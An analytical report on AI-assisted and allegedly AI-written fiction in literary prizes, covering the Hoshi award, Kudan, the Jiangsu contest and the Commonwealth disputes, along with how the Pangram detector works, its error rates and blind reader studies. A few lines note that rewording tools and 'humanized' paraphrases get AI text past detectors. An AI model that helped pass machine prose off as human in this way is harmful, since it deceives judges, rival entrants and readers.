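Shamizui's "Genome Tower" is a series of electronic letters from a virus researcher to a former teacher. Hoping to save a beloved wife, the researcher develops a drug that destroys every virus, but something goes wrong when she takes it. Shamizui's only disclosed use of AI was apparently to supply the name of a disease, which a friend with a medical dictionary could have done without being called a co-author.

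En Shijima won an Excellence Award for "Parallel Self-Mediation Co., Ltd." and said that working with AI felt more like "choosing" than "writing". *Award-Winning AI Literature* takes this to mean that the model generated much more of the story than of "Genome Tower". That is the natural reading, but Shijima could also have chosen between plot ideas and then written the sentences alone.

Rino Takinouchi produced "Erinnerung" by rewriting material from ChatGPT. The story's new scientific content was about CRISPR-Cas9, a gene-editing tool. ChatGPT wrote prose, and Takinouchi's work was closer to that of an editor with unusual freedom to make changes.

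The organisers put all three stories in the same category. In 2025 they had similarly classed "The Last Painter" by Toh Katagiri as AI-assisted, without explaining how. A fellow finalist says Katagiri told the group that every sentence was Katagiri's own. If that is right, three of the five AI-assisted Hoshi-winning stories on the list, including Ashizawa's, contain little or no AI-written prose.

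### What the Hoshi counts can show

Three of the four winners were AI-assisted, although such stories made up less than a quarter of the 2,107 entries. That total includes a junior division for children, and Nikkei gave a single AI count for both divisions. The junior division supplied 12% of the entries in the following round. If its share was the same in this round, and no child used AI, about 27% of the adult stories were AI-assisted. Four winners picked at random from the adult stories would then include three or more AI-assisted ones about 6% of the time. This hints that AI-assisted stories did better than the others, but four winners are too few to establish it.

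The result also depends heavily on the organisers' decision to count "Genome Tower" as AI-assisted because of one made-up disease. If they had counted it as human-written, two of the four winners would have been AI-assisted, and chance alone would produce at least that many about 29% of the time.

Even a larger sample wouldn't show that AI improved anyone's chances. The writers who used it may have been more experienced, or keener on science fiction about technology, the kind of story the award is for. Some of the other 1,616 entrants may have used AI without mentioning it. It is also unclear whether the judges knew which stories involved AI. If they did, they could have favoured those stories or marked them down.

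The counts are better evidence of how fast writers took up AI. Total entries rose by 450 in a year. Entries counted as AI-assisted rose by 398, and all others by only 52. Each person could enter only one story, so a few people submitting many generated stories can't explain the increase. Some of the previous year's entrants may have returned and used AI for the first time, so it didn't necessarily bring in 398 new writers.

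### The end of the Hoshi award

On 30 November 2026 the organisers announced that the award would end with its 14th round. They are judging that round now and plan to honour its winners in February 2027. They wrote that the award had largely fulfilled its original role and gave no other reason, according to TechnoEdge's *日経「星新一賞」が第14回で終了へ、AI作品も受け付けた理系文学賞に幕* (2026). Nozomi Ohmori, who used to judge the award's intermediate stage, guessed on X that the growing number of AI entries was one reason.

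Other Japanese prizes make the guess plausible. The Hayakawa SF Contest, run by a leading science fiction publisher, received 1,012 entries in 2026, up from the usual 400 or so. Someone at the publisher estimated that at least two or three in ten involved generative AI. Prizes pay critics, editors and new writers to read the early rounds, so a surge like this can add millions of yen (tens of thousands of dollars) to the annual cost, according to *AI가 쓴 소설 쏟아져"⋯日 신인문학상 '존폐 위기'* (Kim, 2026).

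The Hoshi award's numbers fit this explanation less well. It received 29,587 stories over its first 13 rounds, an average of 2,276. The 2026 round, which included 491 AI-assisted entries, was smaller than average. The final round drew 2,725, about 20% above the average and far less than Hayakawa's increase. If AI helped to end the award, the reason was probably something other than the amount of reading, such as the difficulty of comparing stories made in such different ways. Nikkei has not said so, and newspapers also end sponsored prizes for financial reasons.

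### Rie Kudan and the Akutagawa Prize

In January 2024, Rie Kudan won the Akutagawa Prize, Japan's most prestigious award for new writers, for *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*. The novel is set in a future Tokyo where people use generative AI for almost everything. After winning, she said that about 5% of the book came directly from AI. Media around the world reported the figure, including AI Business in *Author Admits to Using AI to Write Award-winning Novel*.

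Kudan later corrected her 5% estimate. She had used ChatGPT's output only for the replies of the AI in the novel and had adapted it to suit the surrounding text. In a statement quoted by Good e-Reader, she said the passages came to "barely" a page and that she thought her earlier comments had been overblown. Since the book has 143 pages, 5% would have been about seven pages, so her first estimate was about seven times too high, even though she had nothing obvious to gain from it and it caused her a lot of trouble. A writer who had worked with a model every day for a year would probably find it even harder to give an accurate percentage.

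Kudan understandably kept the prize. The Akutagawa judges choose from fiction that magazines have already published, so she had not filled in an entry form or promised anything about AI. She had disclosed her use of it voluntarily. The AI-generated text was also very short and had an artistic purpose, since it was dialogue for a chatbot character. Novelists have long included advertisements and newspaper cuttings in their books for similar reasons.

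Some people in publishing were still uneasy. A veteran editor told the news agency Kyodo that it is hard to tell whether a writer has used AI, and that some readers may feel cheated. That worry applies more to writers who don't disclose their use of AI than to Kudan's page of chatbot dialogue. Organisers of Japanese prizes began to reconsider their entry terms after Kudan's remarks.

### The Jiangsu science fiction contest

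At the other extreme, AI wrote the whole text in the Chinese case from 2023. Shen Yang, a journalism professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, generated "The Land of Machine Memories" with 66 rounds of prompting in about three hours. The draft reportedly ran to more than 40,000 characters, and Shen entered an excerpt of nearly 6,000, according to Language Log's *AI wins literary prize?* (2023).

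Shen's work consisted largely of giving instructions and rejecting poor results. When asked to rewrite a passage in the style of Kafka, the model wrote that a woman stood there "like a character in Kafka's works", so Shen had to forbid it to use the name. The prompts became public along with the text. Jonathan Smith, who read them and commented on Language Log, found that many asked for the next paragraph of an outline, while others demanded something wildly original. When asked for a shocking ending, the model wrote that everything had been a simulation.

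Fu Changyi, one of the contest's judges, had encouraged Shen to enter. Fu told the *Wuhan Evening News* that he did not tell the other judges where the text came from because he wanted to see what they would think of it. *Award-Winning AI Literature* also reports that the organiser invited Shen and hid the experiment from the judges. At least one person inside the contest therefore knew about the AI from the beginning, so this was not a case of a contest discovering a deception and then forgiving it.

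The story won a second prize in a popular science and science fiction competition for young people, run by an association in Jiangsu, a province on China's east coast. The contest was much more modest than the national literary award people have often called it. It attracted nearly 200 entries, and Language Log lists six grand prizes, 14 first prizes, 18 second prizes and 27 third prizes. Shen's excerpt was thus one of 38 entries in the top three tiers, about a fifth of the total.

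Those prizes total 65, about a third of the entries, whereas *Award-Winning AI Literature* reports 90 awards, or nearly half. The larger figure may include lesser honours.

The result shows that a machine-written excerpt could get past judges who weren't looking for one, in a contest that gave 18 second prizes. The experiment was poorly controlled because there was only one such text, a professor had selected and guided it, and a judge who knew it was machine-written had invited it. The other entrants had not agreed to take part in an experiment, but with so many second prizes, the harm to any one of them was probably small.

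### The Prix Pascal

On 21 October 2026, the day Boréal broke with Thélyson Orélien, French technology entrepreneurs Philippe Rodriguez, Albin Serviant and Gilles Mentré announced the Prix Pascal, a prize for books written with AI, which they called the first of its kind. Writers anywhere in the world can enter unpublished fiction in French that they co-wrote with an AI, provided they don't have a publisher for it, according to The Straits Times' *New literary prize launched for books ‘written with AI’* (2026).

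The prize had no jury and no announced prize money at its launch. Entries were due by 30 November, and the founders planned to present the award in mid-December. That left writers 40 days to finish a book and the future judges about two weeks to read all the entries. This schedule suits people who already work with AI models, but it doesn't suggest that the founders expected careful revision.

Entrants to the Prix Pascal must have written with an AI, so entering is itself a kind of disclosure. The announcement, as The Straits Times reported it, set no minimum for the AI's share and did not mention prompts, drafts or any other record that entrants would have to supply. Entrants to this prize have a reason to exaggerate the AI's role, while the usual problem is that they hide it. A novelist with an unsold manuscript could ask a chatbot to name one character and then enter the book as a collaboration.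 That might count as one under the Hoshi organisers' standard, which counted the name of a disease.

The Hoshi award had already welcomed AI-assisted writing for 13 years, so the claim to be first is wrong if it means the first prize to do so. The University of California, Santa Barbara also ran a contest in 2024 that invited human, machine and mixed entries. In 2021 an AI-generated book, *Výsledky vzniku* by "Liza Gennart", won Slovakia's annual prize for the best original book of poetry. Liza Gennart is a version of GPT-2, an early language model, that Zuzana Husárová and Ľubomír Panák trained on 2,108 Slovak works. They selected and lightly edited its poems.

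The narrower claim that the Prix Pascal is the first prize reserved for fiction co-written with a language model may be true. It excludes any book written without AI, whereas the Hoshi award and the Santa Barbara contest were also open to human work. None of the other earlier awards in *Award-Winning AI Literature* seems to have had such a restriction either. But the list is one writer's collection of winners, so a small contest could easily have introduced the same rule before the French founders did.

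### What disclosure settles

Complete disclosure settles whether the author was honest. In 2026, the American writer Luke Stoffel won a silver medal from the Independent Book Publishers Association for a memoir. Stoffel used ChatGPT for grammar and to help structure the book, and says that both the book and the award submission disclosed this. The association's guidelines did not forbid it. Nobody needed a detector or a forensic examiner, and readers who dislike the practice can object to the rule without accusing the author of dishonesty.

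Even when a prize permits AI, organisers have to rely on writers to say how they used it. Permitting AI gives writers less reason to lie, but some will still understate what the model did because they fear the judges will think less of the story, and what happened at AlphaPolis won't ease that fear.

Some of South Korea's well-known annual newspaper contests for new writers now restrict AI, while others require entrants to state what they used it for and how much, according to *신춘문예도 'AI 활용 기준' 논란…창작 허용 범위 어디까지?* (Lee, 2026). Asking what AI was used for is probably more useful than asking how much. Kudan's percentage was badly wrong, but she told readers what they needed to know when she explained that the text was a fictional chatbot's dialogue.

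The Santa Barbara contest required all entrants to document how they had worked. Its first-prize winner, Ruei-Jie Chang, got the initial idea for the story from ChatGPT, had Claude organise and translate a draft in mixed Mandarin and English, and then revised it. Judges can use a description this specific, whereas the label "AI-assisted" covers both Takinouchi's rewriting of a machine draft and Shamizui's use of AI for the disease.

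The organisers must then decide when to show the judges this information. If the judges see it before they read, they may mark a story down for a trivial use of AI or be too impressed by an ingenious one. If they see it only after voting, as Marina Hoshi originally intended, they judge every text on equal terms but can't consider how much of it the author wrote. The organisers could let the judges choose a shortlist before reading the statements, which would keep most of the benefit of anonymity.

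The judges still have to decide what they are rewarding. At the 2018 ceremony, a Nikkei executive said the Hoshi award gives more weight to what people write than to how they write it, Dentsu-ho reported. Scientists and astronauts have sat on its juries. An author can deserve a prize for an idea even if a model supplied some of the sentences. Style is much harder to reward in this way, because the judges would have to decide how much credit a writer earns for having the taste to keep a good sentence that a machine produced.

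## How readers and software identify machine prose

Disclosure helps only when a writer who used AI admits it. The accused winners of the Commonwealth and Caine prizes say they had nothing to disclose, so their critics had to argue from the wording of the stories. Some pointed to habits of style, and others relied on software.

Most of the phrases critics quoted come from "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir. Nazir denies using AI, and the Commonwealth Foundation cleared the story after examining drafts and notes.

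### The signs readers cited

Nabeel Qureshi, who first accused Nazir, set out the evidence in the New Statesman. The best-known sign of machine prose is a sentence that rejects one or more descriptions before giving the right one, "not X, not Y, but Z". The second sentence of Nazir's story starts with "Not the bees' neat industry" and later continues "but a belly sound". Barney found a similar pattern in the description of a stuffy room, "No fan, no bulb, no hum".

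Lists of three are another common complaint about AI prose. When *The Independent* ran the story through Pangram, the software picked out "damp earth, woodsmoke and the sour tang of fermenting cocoa" as a typical AI grouping, according to Newswav.

Another possible sign of machine prose is humming. Nazir's story opens with "They say the grove still hums at noon", which Thomas quotes in *Is the end of writing finally upon us?* Qureshi compared the line with a story that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted in March 2025 to advertise a model's fiction. That story described constraints as "humming like a server farm at midnight". Nazir's story also uses a metaphor for quiet, saying that "silence in a village is smoke".

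Readers joked most about the metaphors. Thomas quotes a description of Zoongie, whose walk "made benches become men", and one of a woman who is "big in the way of women who never apologize to furniture". Qureshi complained that such lines seem to make sense but become odder the longer one thinks about them. Barney objected to "even the shadows seemed tired" in Sharon Aruparayil's "Mehendi Nights". Aruparayil also denies using AI, and the Foundation cleared her too.

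Models probably pick up some of these habits from learning to predict the next word, since a request for literary fiction makes the typical wording of literary fiction more likely. Others may come from later training on people's ratings of their answers. A rater who compares short passages quickly may prefer a neat contrast or a striking simile, even if the image stops making sense on a second reading. The "not X, but Y" pattern is especially easy to use because it adds emphasis to almost any statement and requires no further knowledge of the scene. Qureshi adds that a program can check a proof or a chess game but can't easily judge whether a story is a masterpiece, so training does little to encourage odd, original prose.

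People use all these patterns too, and the models learned them from human writing. Caesar's "I came, I saw, I conquered" is a list of three. Barney compared Nazir's metaphors to those of Ocean Vuong, a human poet and novelist, which weakens the idea that only a machine would write them. People who read a lot of chatbot prose may also start to imitate it, as Qureshi fears. Such a writer could show every sign on the list without having used a model.

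A sign is therefore useful only if it is much more common in machine prose than in comparable human prose. The Pangram analysis that *The Independent* obtained also flagged the word "stubborn" and the phrase "as if it had". Both may well be more common in AI-generated text, but they also appear in a great many human stories. Many weak signs together can make a decent case, but here, as in the Caine dispute, the critics quoted examples instead of counting them.

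### How well experienced readers do

Qureshi wrote that heavy use of AI had made its rhythms familiar, and that a few sentences were enough to be certain. Some people do seem to acquire this skill. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired annotators to read 300 English non-fiction articles, label each as human-written or AI-generated, and explain why. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro generated the AI articles.

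Annotators who often used language models for writing were very good at identifying AI-generated text, without any special training or feedback. The majority vote of five such annotators was wrong about only one article in 300, which beat most of the detectors in the study. They did well even when the researchers had paraphrased or "humanized" the AI text to disguise it. They relied heavily on particular words, but also noticed more complex features that are hard for software to assess.

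This is good evidence that practised readers' hunches can be worth investigating, but weaker support for any one reader's certainty about a short story. A vote of five usually cancels out some individual mistakes, and the articles were non-fiction, where readers expect fewer strange metaphors. The annotators also didn't know the suspected answer when they began, unlike the social media users who joined in after Qureshi's post.

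### How Pangram learned to classify text

Some older detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model, because models tend to choose likely words. This fails on famous human texts such as the Declaration of Independence, which are predictable to a model that has seen them many times. Pangram instead uses a neural network that learns from labelled examples, according to *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) by Emi and Spero, who both work for the company.

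They began with about 28 million human-written documents from 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed. For each human text they chose for training, they had a language model write a "mirror" on the same topic and of similar length. The mirror of a three-star restaurant review, for example, would be an AI-written three-star review of the same restaurant. Sometimes the model had to continue from the human text's opening sentences. Matching the texts this way makes the network rely mainly on how they are written, because it could otherwise have learned to tell human and AI texts apart by their subjects.

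Emi and Spero then ran the trained network on a much larger collection of human texts to find those it wrongly flagged. They added a sample of these mistakes to the training set, together with new mirrors, and retrained the network, repeating the process until it stopped helping. This procedure, called hard negative mining, cut the false-positive rate on creative writing from 1.51% to 0.02%, and on books from 0.85% to 0.01%.

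They measured those rates on texts kept out of training but taken from the same collections. In their comparison with rival detectors, most of the creative writing came from a Reddit forum for story prompts, and the books came from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly very old works. If the held-out texts were similar, the rates may not apply to a literary story written in 2025.

The report shows that a detector can make more errors on kinds of writing it wasn't trained on. When Emi and Spero left all email out of the training data, the network wrongly flagged 0.8% of the emails in a large archive from Enron, the collapsed energy company. That rate is low, but it is 40 times the rate they reported for creative writing. Nicholas Andrews warned about this kind of problem in May. After Emi and Spero trained the network on such emails, it made no errors in a test of 1,000.

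Pangram has a commercial interest in these results. It sells its detector at a standard price of five cents per 100 words (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier models need only one text*). A literary scandal is good publicity, and the company's website shows its post about the Commonwealth winners under an advertisement for its browser extension. Pangram has also used Russell's study of human readers to promote itself as the only detector that beats the experts. Russell later joined the company as a research intern. Pangram would lose customers if people caught it making many false accusations, but a false positive is hard to prove when the author has no drafts. Emi and Spero themselves strongly discourage relying on Pangram alone to judge plagiarism or academic misconduct.

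### From segments to a percentage

Pangram splits documents longer than about 400 words into segments by moving a window along the text, according to *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026). If a story has 20 segments and Pangram classifies 18 of them as AI-written, its AI fraction is 90%. Reclassifying one segment would change this score by five percentage points, so small differences in how people paste in the text could explain why the published scores for "Mehendi Nights" vary slightly. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) instead counted every segment that Pangram did not label "Human Written", including AI-assisted ones.

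*I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* (deBoer, 2026) describes a more worrying inconsistency, which the writer Freddie deBoer found after a reader accused him of using AI in an old essay. Pangram classified a section of about 300 words as 100% AI-generated, but classified the full essay of about 5,000 words, including that section, as 100% human-written, both with high confidence. When deBoer split the section into smaller pieces, Pangram classified those as human-written too. He says that no language model has written or edited anything he publishes.

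His example is a good reason to distrust scores for extracts, such as those the anonymous X account posted about Thélyson Orélien's novel. Pangram flagged the stories by Nazir and John Edward DeMicoli from beginning to end, so this example counts less against their scores. DeMicoli is another Commonwealth winner who denies using AI and whom the Foundation cleared.

Even a score of 100% doesn't show who invented the story. Desai and colleagues treat the source of a text's ideas and the source of its prose as separate questions, because a person can come up with the plot and then have a model write or polish the sentences. Their benchmarks count human text as AI prose after even a light edit by a language model. Pangram requires more editing before it labels text as AI-assisted.

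### How often Pangram is wrong

Several outside groups have tested Pangram. Epoch AI, a research group, reported its results for fiction separately, which makes its test the most relevant here. It used 165 passages of about 500 words, all from before 2022 and by published short-fiction writers. Pangram and a rival, GPTZero, flagged none of them as AI-generated, while a third detector, Originality.ai, flagged 16, or 10%. Epoch then had three language models write fiction. Pangram caught all 99 passages written from a basic prompt and 98 of the 99 in which the models imitated a particular author.

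Pangram produced no false positives on Epoch's 165 fiction passages, which suggests a true false-positive rate below about 2%. But Epoch took five passages from each author, so the sample covered only 33 writers. If Pangram's mistakes depend on a writer's style, the number of writers matters more than the number of passages, and Pangram could misclassify the work of as many as 9% of writers. The 33 were also well known, so Pangram's training data may have included some of their work.

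*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) used 150 excerpts by writers with graduate training in creative writing. The AI detector Pangram gave all but a few of them an AI likelihood of 0, and most of the AI excerpts a likelihood of 1. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas tested detectors on a collection that included 1,992 human passages, some of them from novels, according to The Decoder. Pangram was the only tool that could keep false positives at or below 0.5% without becoming less accurate. Jabarian and Imas declared no conflicts of interest. The commercial detectors they tested were less accurate on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth's summary, so they are poorly suited to very short poems.

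The largest tests cover mostly other kinds of writing. Desai and colleagues, who include Russell and Pangram's Bradley Emi, found that Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human texts in English and caught 97% of fully AI-generated ones. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period, almost exactly the rate of one in 10,000 that the company advertises.

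Pangram's false-positive rate is probably tiny for ordinary English prose. It is probably low for fiction too, but the fiction samples are much smaller and include few new stories by unknown writers, whom the Commonwealth prize exists to find. Error rates may also vary with a writer's language background.

Detectors are less reliable when they label a text partly AI-written than when they label it fully AI-written. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT's release. Pangram rarely labelled these "AI", but the false-positive rate was much higher when "mixed" labels were also counted.

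Pangram is better at avoiding false positives than at catching all AI text. In The Atlantic's *America Has a Pangram Problem*, its chief executive, Max Spero, pointed to a test in which it missed about one AI text in 70. But when the magazine's reporter put chatbot articles through a program that rewords AI text, Pangram classified every result as human. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote something. *SnapJudge* (2026) found that Pangram 4 caught only about a third of AI-written mathematical proofs, so its accuracy on one kind of text may not carry over to another.

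A detector's accuracy also depends on its version. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) tested Pangram on abstracts of scientific papers in March 2026, soon after the release of GPT 5.4. Pangram 3.2 classified 66% of that model's abstracts as fully human, though it correctly recognized the human abstracts. It did far better on the GPT 5.4 abstracts after an update in May.

Other detectors often disagree with Pangram. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had flagged, through GPTZero. The two detectors disagreed about 118 articles, and only Pangram had flagged 108 of those. It is therefore not surprising that QuillBot disagreed with Pangram about Nazir's story. GPTZero did almost as well as Pangram on Epoch's fiction, so its results on the disputed stories would be more informative than QuillBot's.

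General chatbots have also become good at detection. Desai and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of AI texts, the same as Pangram, and wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human texts. They conclude that *Granta* was "just a few months early" when it asked Claude about Nazir's story in May. That is a bit generous to *Granta*, because a few months made a large difference. On a smaller sample, GPT-5.2, from 2025, scored 75% for identifying who wrote the prose, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 94% in November 2026. Asking a new model about "The Serpent in the Grove" today would have another problem, since its training data may include coverage of the scandal.

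### Pangram's test of past Commonwealth winners

After the accusation against Nazir, Pangram checked the regional winners in the Foundation's archive, which goes back to 2012 and, at five winners a year, has 65 stories from before 2025. None of those stories appeared to be AI-written, according to Russell's summary in Scroll.in. Pangram flagged one of the five winners from 2025 and three of the five from 2026.

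The 2025 story was "Descend" by Chanel Sutherland, a Vincentian Canadian writer who also won the overall prize that year. Pangram gave it an AI fraction of 88%. According to Longreads, Sutherland did not respond when Vauhini Vara asked for comment through Sutherland's website. No later reply is publicly known, and the Foundation's published findings cover only the 2026 winners. The score is the only public evidence about how Sutherland wrote the story. The New Statesman article mentions two flagged stories from 2025, but Pangram's account has only one. Kejera objected that all this testing took place without the authors' express permission.

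The earlier winners are useful because their origin is hardly in doubt. If the prize followed its usual timetable, entries for 2023 closed four weeks before ChatGPT came out, so people almost certainly wrote at least 60 of the 65 stories.

If Pangram wrongly flagged 5% of stories like these, it would have only about a 4% chance (0.95^65) of making no mistakes on 65 of them. The true rate is therefore probably below 5%. It could be far lower, but we can't tell from this test, because even a detector that wrongly flagged one story in 100 would make no mistakes about half the time.

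Now take 5% as a pessimistic estimate and assume that people wrote all five of the 2026 stories. There are ten ways to pick three stories out of five, so the chance of exactly three false flags is:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² ≈ 0.0011

Including the chances of four or five false flags brings the total probability to 0.0012, or about one in 860. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it would be about one in 100,000.

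These numbers exaggerate the case against the writers, partly because Nazir's story shouldn't be in the calculation. Pangram tested the archive because somebody had already flagged that story. For the other four winners from 2026, a 5% false-positive rate gives about a one in 70 chance that two or more would be falsely flagged, which is still unlikely but much less so than the original numbers imply.

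The calculation also treats the stories as independent, although the same panel chose all five. If the 2026 judges liked lush prose full of metaphors, and Pangram wrongly flagged 30% of human stories in that style, it would produce three or more false flags about one year in six. The style would have to be new, perhaps because people have begun to pick up habits from chatbot prose, since an older style would have caused some flags before 2025 as well. The flags therefore can't be explained by the formula that some critics say Commonwealth winners have always followed, a claim Kejera disputes.

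As with the earlier Caine winners, Pangram may have seen some of these stories during training. *Scanning for Pangram errors* (VeryFinePrint, 2026) discusses this risk of memorisation. VeryFinePrint, who runs a romance book community, also found no flags among web fiction from before ChatGPT. The training pool that Emi and Spero described ended in 2021, so the winners from 2022 to 2024 are a fairer test, but there are only 15 of them. No flags among 15 stories would be compatible with an error rate as high as 18%, and at that rate the chance of three or more false flags among five stories would be about 4%. Memorisation is probably not the main problem, though, because Emi and Spero used only texts licensed for commercial use, and most stories in *Granta* presumably are not.

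A new version of the detector could also affect the calculation. Pangram released version 3.3 in May 2026, the month of the scandal, and *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* reports that it was better at detecting AI in texts of more than 2,000 words, which include Commonwealth stories. A version that flags more machine prose can also flag more human prose, so the low error rates from tests of older versions may not apply. But if Pangram ran all the winners through the same version, the update can't by itself explain why the flags began in 2025.

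The 2026 results are unlikely to be due to chance. If the Foundation was right to clear all three writers, Pangram probably makes a systematic mistake with recent literary fiction. Desai and colleagues tested Pangram and several chatbots on 200 stories that were newer than the detectors' training data, and accuracy fell by at most 3.4%. This is evidence against a widespread problem, but the test could easily have missed one that affects a particular style. A larger test would need new stories by writers who can document their drafts.

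### What one flag proves

Pangram's false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags as AI-generated. VeryFinePrint wrote that, with a rate of one in 10,000, there is only a one in 10,000 chance that a person wrote a flagged text. But that chance also depends on the base rate, the share of all entries that are AI-generated.

Bayes' rule combines these numbers. If *b* is the base rate, *c* is the share of AI-generated stories that the detector catches and *f* is the false-positive rate, then:

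probability that a flagged story is AI-generated = (*c* × *b*) ÷ (*c* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Suppose that 1% of the 7,806 entries for the 2026 Commonwealth prize were AI-generated, and that a detector catches 97% of AI stories and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. It would flag 76 of the 78 AI stories and 77 of the 7,728 human ones, so a flagged entry would be slightly more likely to be human-written than AI-generated. If 20% of the entries were AI-generated, the detector would correctly flag 1,514 stories and wrongly flag 62, so 96% of the flagged entries would be AI-generated.

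| False-positive rate | If 1% of entries are AI-generated | If 20% of entries are AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in 100 | 16% | 83% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 96% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 99.96% |

*Probability that a flagged story is AI-generated, if the detector catches 97% of AI stories.*

Nobody knows what share of Commonwealth prize entries are AI-generated. Japan's Hoshi award counted 23% of its 2026 entries as partly AI-created, but it allowed AI and its count included light uses, so the share of fully generated stories in an ordinary contest may be much lower.

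If an organiser scanned all 7,806 entries and people had written every one, a false-positive rate of one in 100 would produce about 78 false flags. A rate of one in 10,000 would produce fewer than one on average.

The table describes a typical flagged entry, but a particular story may not be typical. *Pangram is not an oracle* (Emily, 2026) discusses what a tool's general accuracy means for one text. It was prompted by the accusation against Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, who denied using AI and was later cleared by the Caine Prize. If a story is written in a style that Pangram often gets wrong, Pangram's average error rate is the wrong number to use.

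Other evidence, such as dated drafts, also changes the probability that a flagged story is AI-generated. Suppose an honest writer is 50 times as likely to have such drafts as someone who used a model. With a base rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of one in 100, the drafts would lower the probability from 96% to about 33%. With a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, they would lower it only to 98%. The figure of 50 is invented, and very good drafts could justify a much higher one. But the example helps explain why the two reviews convinced people who doubt that Pangram's advertised error rate applies to this kind of fiction, but not people who trust that rate.

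## How AI fiction fares when readers do not know the author

If Pangram was right about the 2026 winners, an experienced panel chose a machine's story over thousands of others. Researchers have partly tested whether this is plausible by showing people human and machine prose without saying which is which. The results depend mostly on who reads the text and how the writer used the model.

### Early comparisons

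In 2024 the computer scientist Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues compared stories by language models with stories from *The New Yorker*, and the models did badly. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, a later paper by Chakrabarty and two co-authors, summed up the result as showing that prompting alone could not produce literary fiction to match a trained professional's.

A poetry study found the opposite in the same year. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery showed ordinary readers poems by famous poets and poems generated by AI, and the readers rated the AI poems higher. Porter and Machery suggested that the AI poems were simpler and so easier for non-experts to understand. Readers may also have thought the difficult human poems were incoherent AI writing.

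*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) attributes such conflicts to differences between readers. It combines five sets of ratings, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers, to estimate which features of a text each reader valued. Most non-experts valued readability and rich wording, while most experts cared more about how a theme develops and how varied the rhetoric is. A fluent story with an underdeveloped theme could therefore please most non-experts but disappoint most experts.

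### Trained writers against three models

Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg of Columbia Law School and Paramveer Dhillon of the University of Michigan then ran a much larger test. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all of whom held or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual American postgraduate degree in creative writing. Each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. For each passage, the writer received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed summary of what should happen. The writers earned $75 a passage and had no time limit.

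The researchers used language models in two ways. First they prompted GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with the same instructions that the writers received, which doesn't change the models themselves. Then they fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a narrower set of texts. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors, cut them into short passages and had GPT-4o summarise each one. For each author, they trained a separate copy of the model to turn the summaries back into the author's prose. They left the passage that the human writers were imitating out of the training data.

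The 28 writers also judged the passages, though never their own, as did 516 college-educated general readers from Britain and the United States. Judges saw a human passage and an AI passage with the same content and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, they also saw a passage by the author being imitated and chose the imitation closer to it in style.

| Share of choices that went to the AI passage | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
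|---|---|---|
| Prompted model, writing quality | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted model, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned model, writing quality | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned model, closeness to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

The figures for the prompted models are calculated from odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger than they were. For writing quality, the MFA-trained readers' odds ratio was 0.13, which the paper describes as roughly an eightfold preference for the human passages. But this ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. If *p* is the share of choices that went to the AI passage, then:

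odds ratio = (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))²

An odds ratio of 0.13 implies that trained readers chose the AI passage about 27% of the time, so they preferred the human passage by a little under three to one. The same conversion reproduces the percentages the paper reports for the fine-tuned models.

Trained readers clearly preferred the human prose to that of the prompted model, but narrowly preferred the AI prose after fine-tuning. The 95% confidence interval for their 58% preference runs from about 52% to 63%. General readers preferred the AI prose even when the model had only been prompted, but they barely agreed about individual passages. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, they scored 0.08 for the quality of the prompted passages, compared with 0.41 for the trained readers. The trained readers' agreement rose to 0.67 after fine-tuning. They usually agreed about which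 passage in a pair was better, which was sometimes the human one and sometimes the AI one.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analysed the reasons judges gave for their choices. General readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and organisation, and often said a passage was easier to follow. Trained readers wrote more about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. Chakrabarty later interviewed 21 of the writers. After learning that they had preferred AI passages, many said they could no longer confidently tell good machine prose from human prose.

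The same paper reports that experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of cases with prompting and the AI text in 62% after fine-tuning. A majority vote of three experts decided each pair, which probably explains the wider margins. These figures come from the same experiment, so they are not independent confirmation.

The human writers may have been at a disadvantage because they had to imitate somebody else. Prizes usually reward a writer's own voice, and a very good writer may be a mediocre mimic. The researchers didn't compare the models' work with the famous authors' own passages because judges might have recognised those passages or found them online. Literary Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us* describes graduate students who preferred AI imitations of writers such as Junot Díaz to the writers' own work, or couldn't tell them apart. That description comes from an account of an essay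 by Vauhini Vara in *The New Yorker*, but the published experiment contains no such comparison.

### Blind tests reported in 2026

The models in that experiment date from 2024. In March 2026 *The New York Times* published a quiz with newer examples, in which readers chose the better of two short passages. More than 86,000 people took part, and 54% preferred the AI text, according to *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*.

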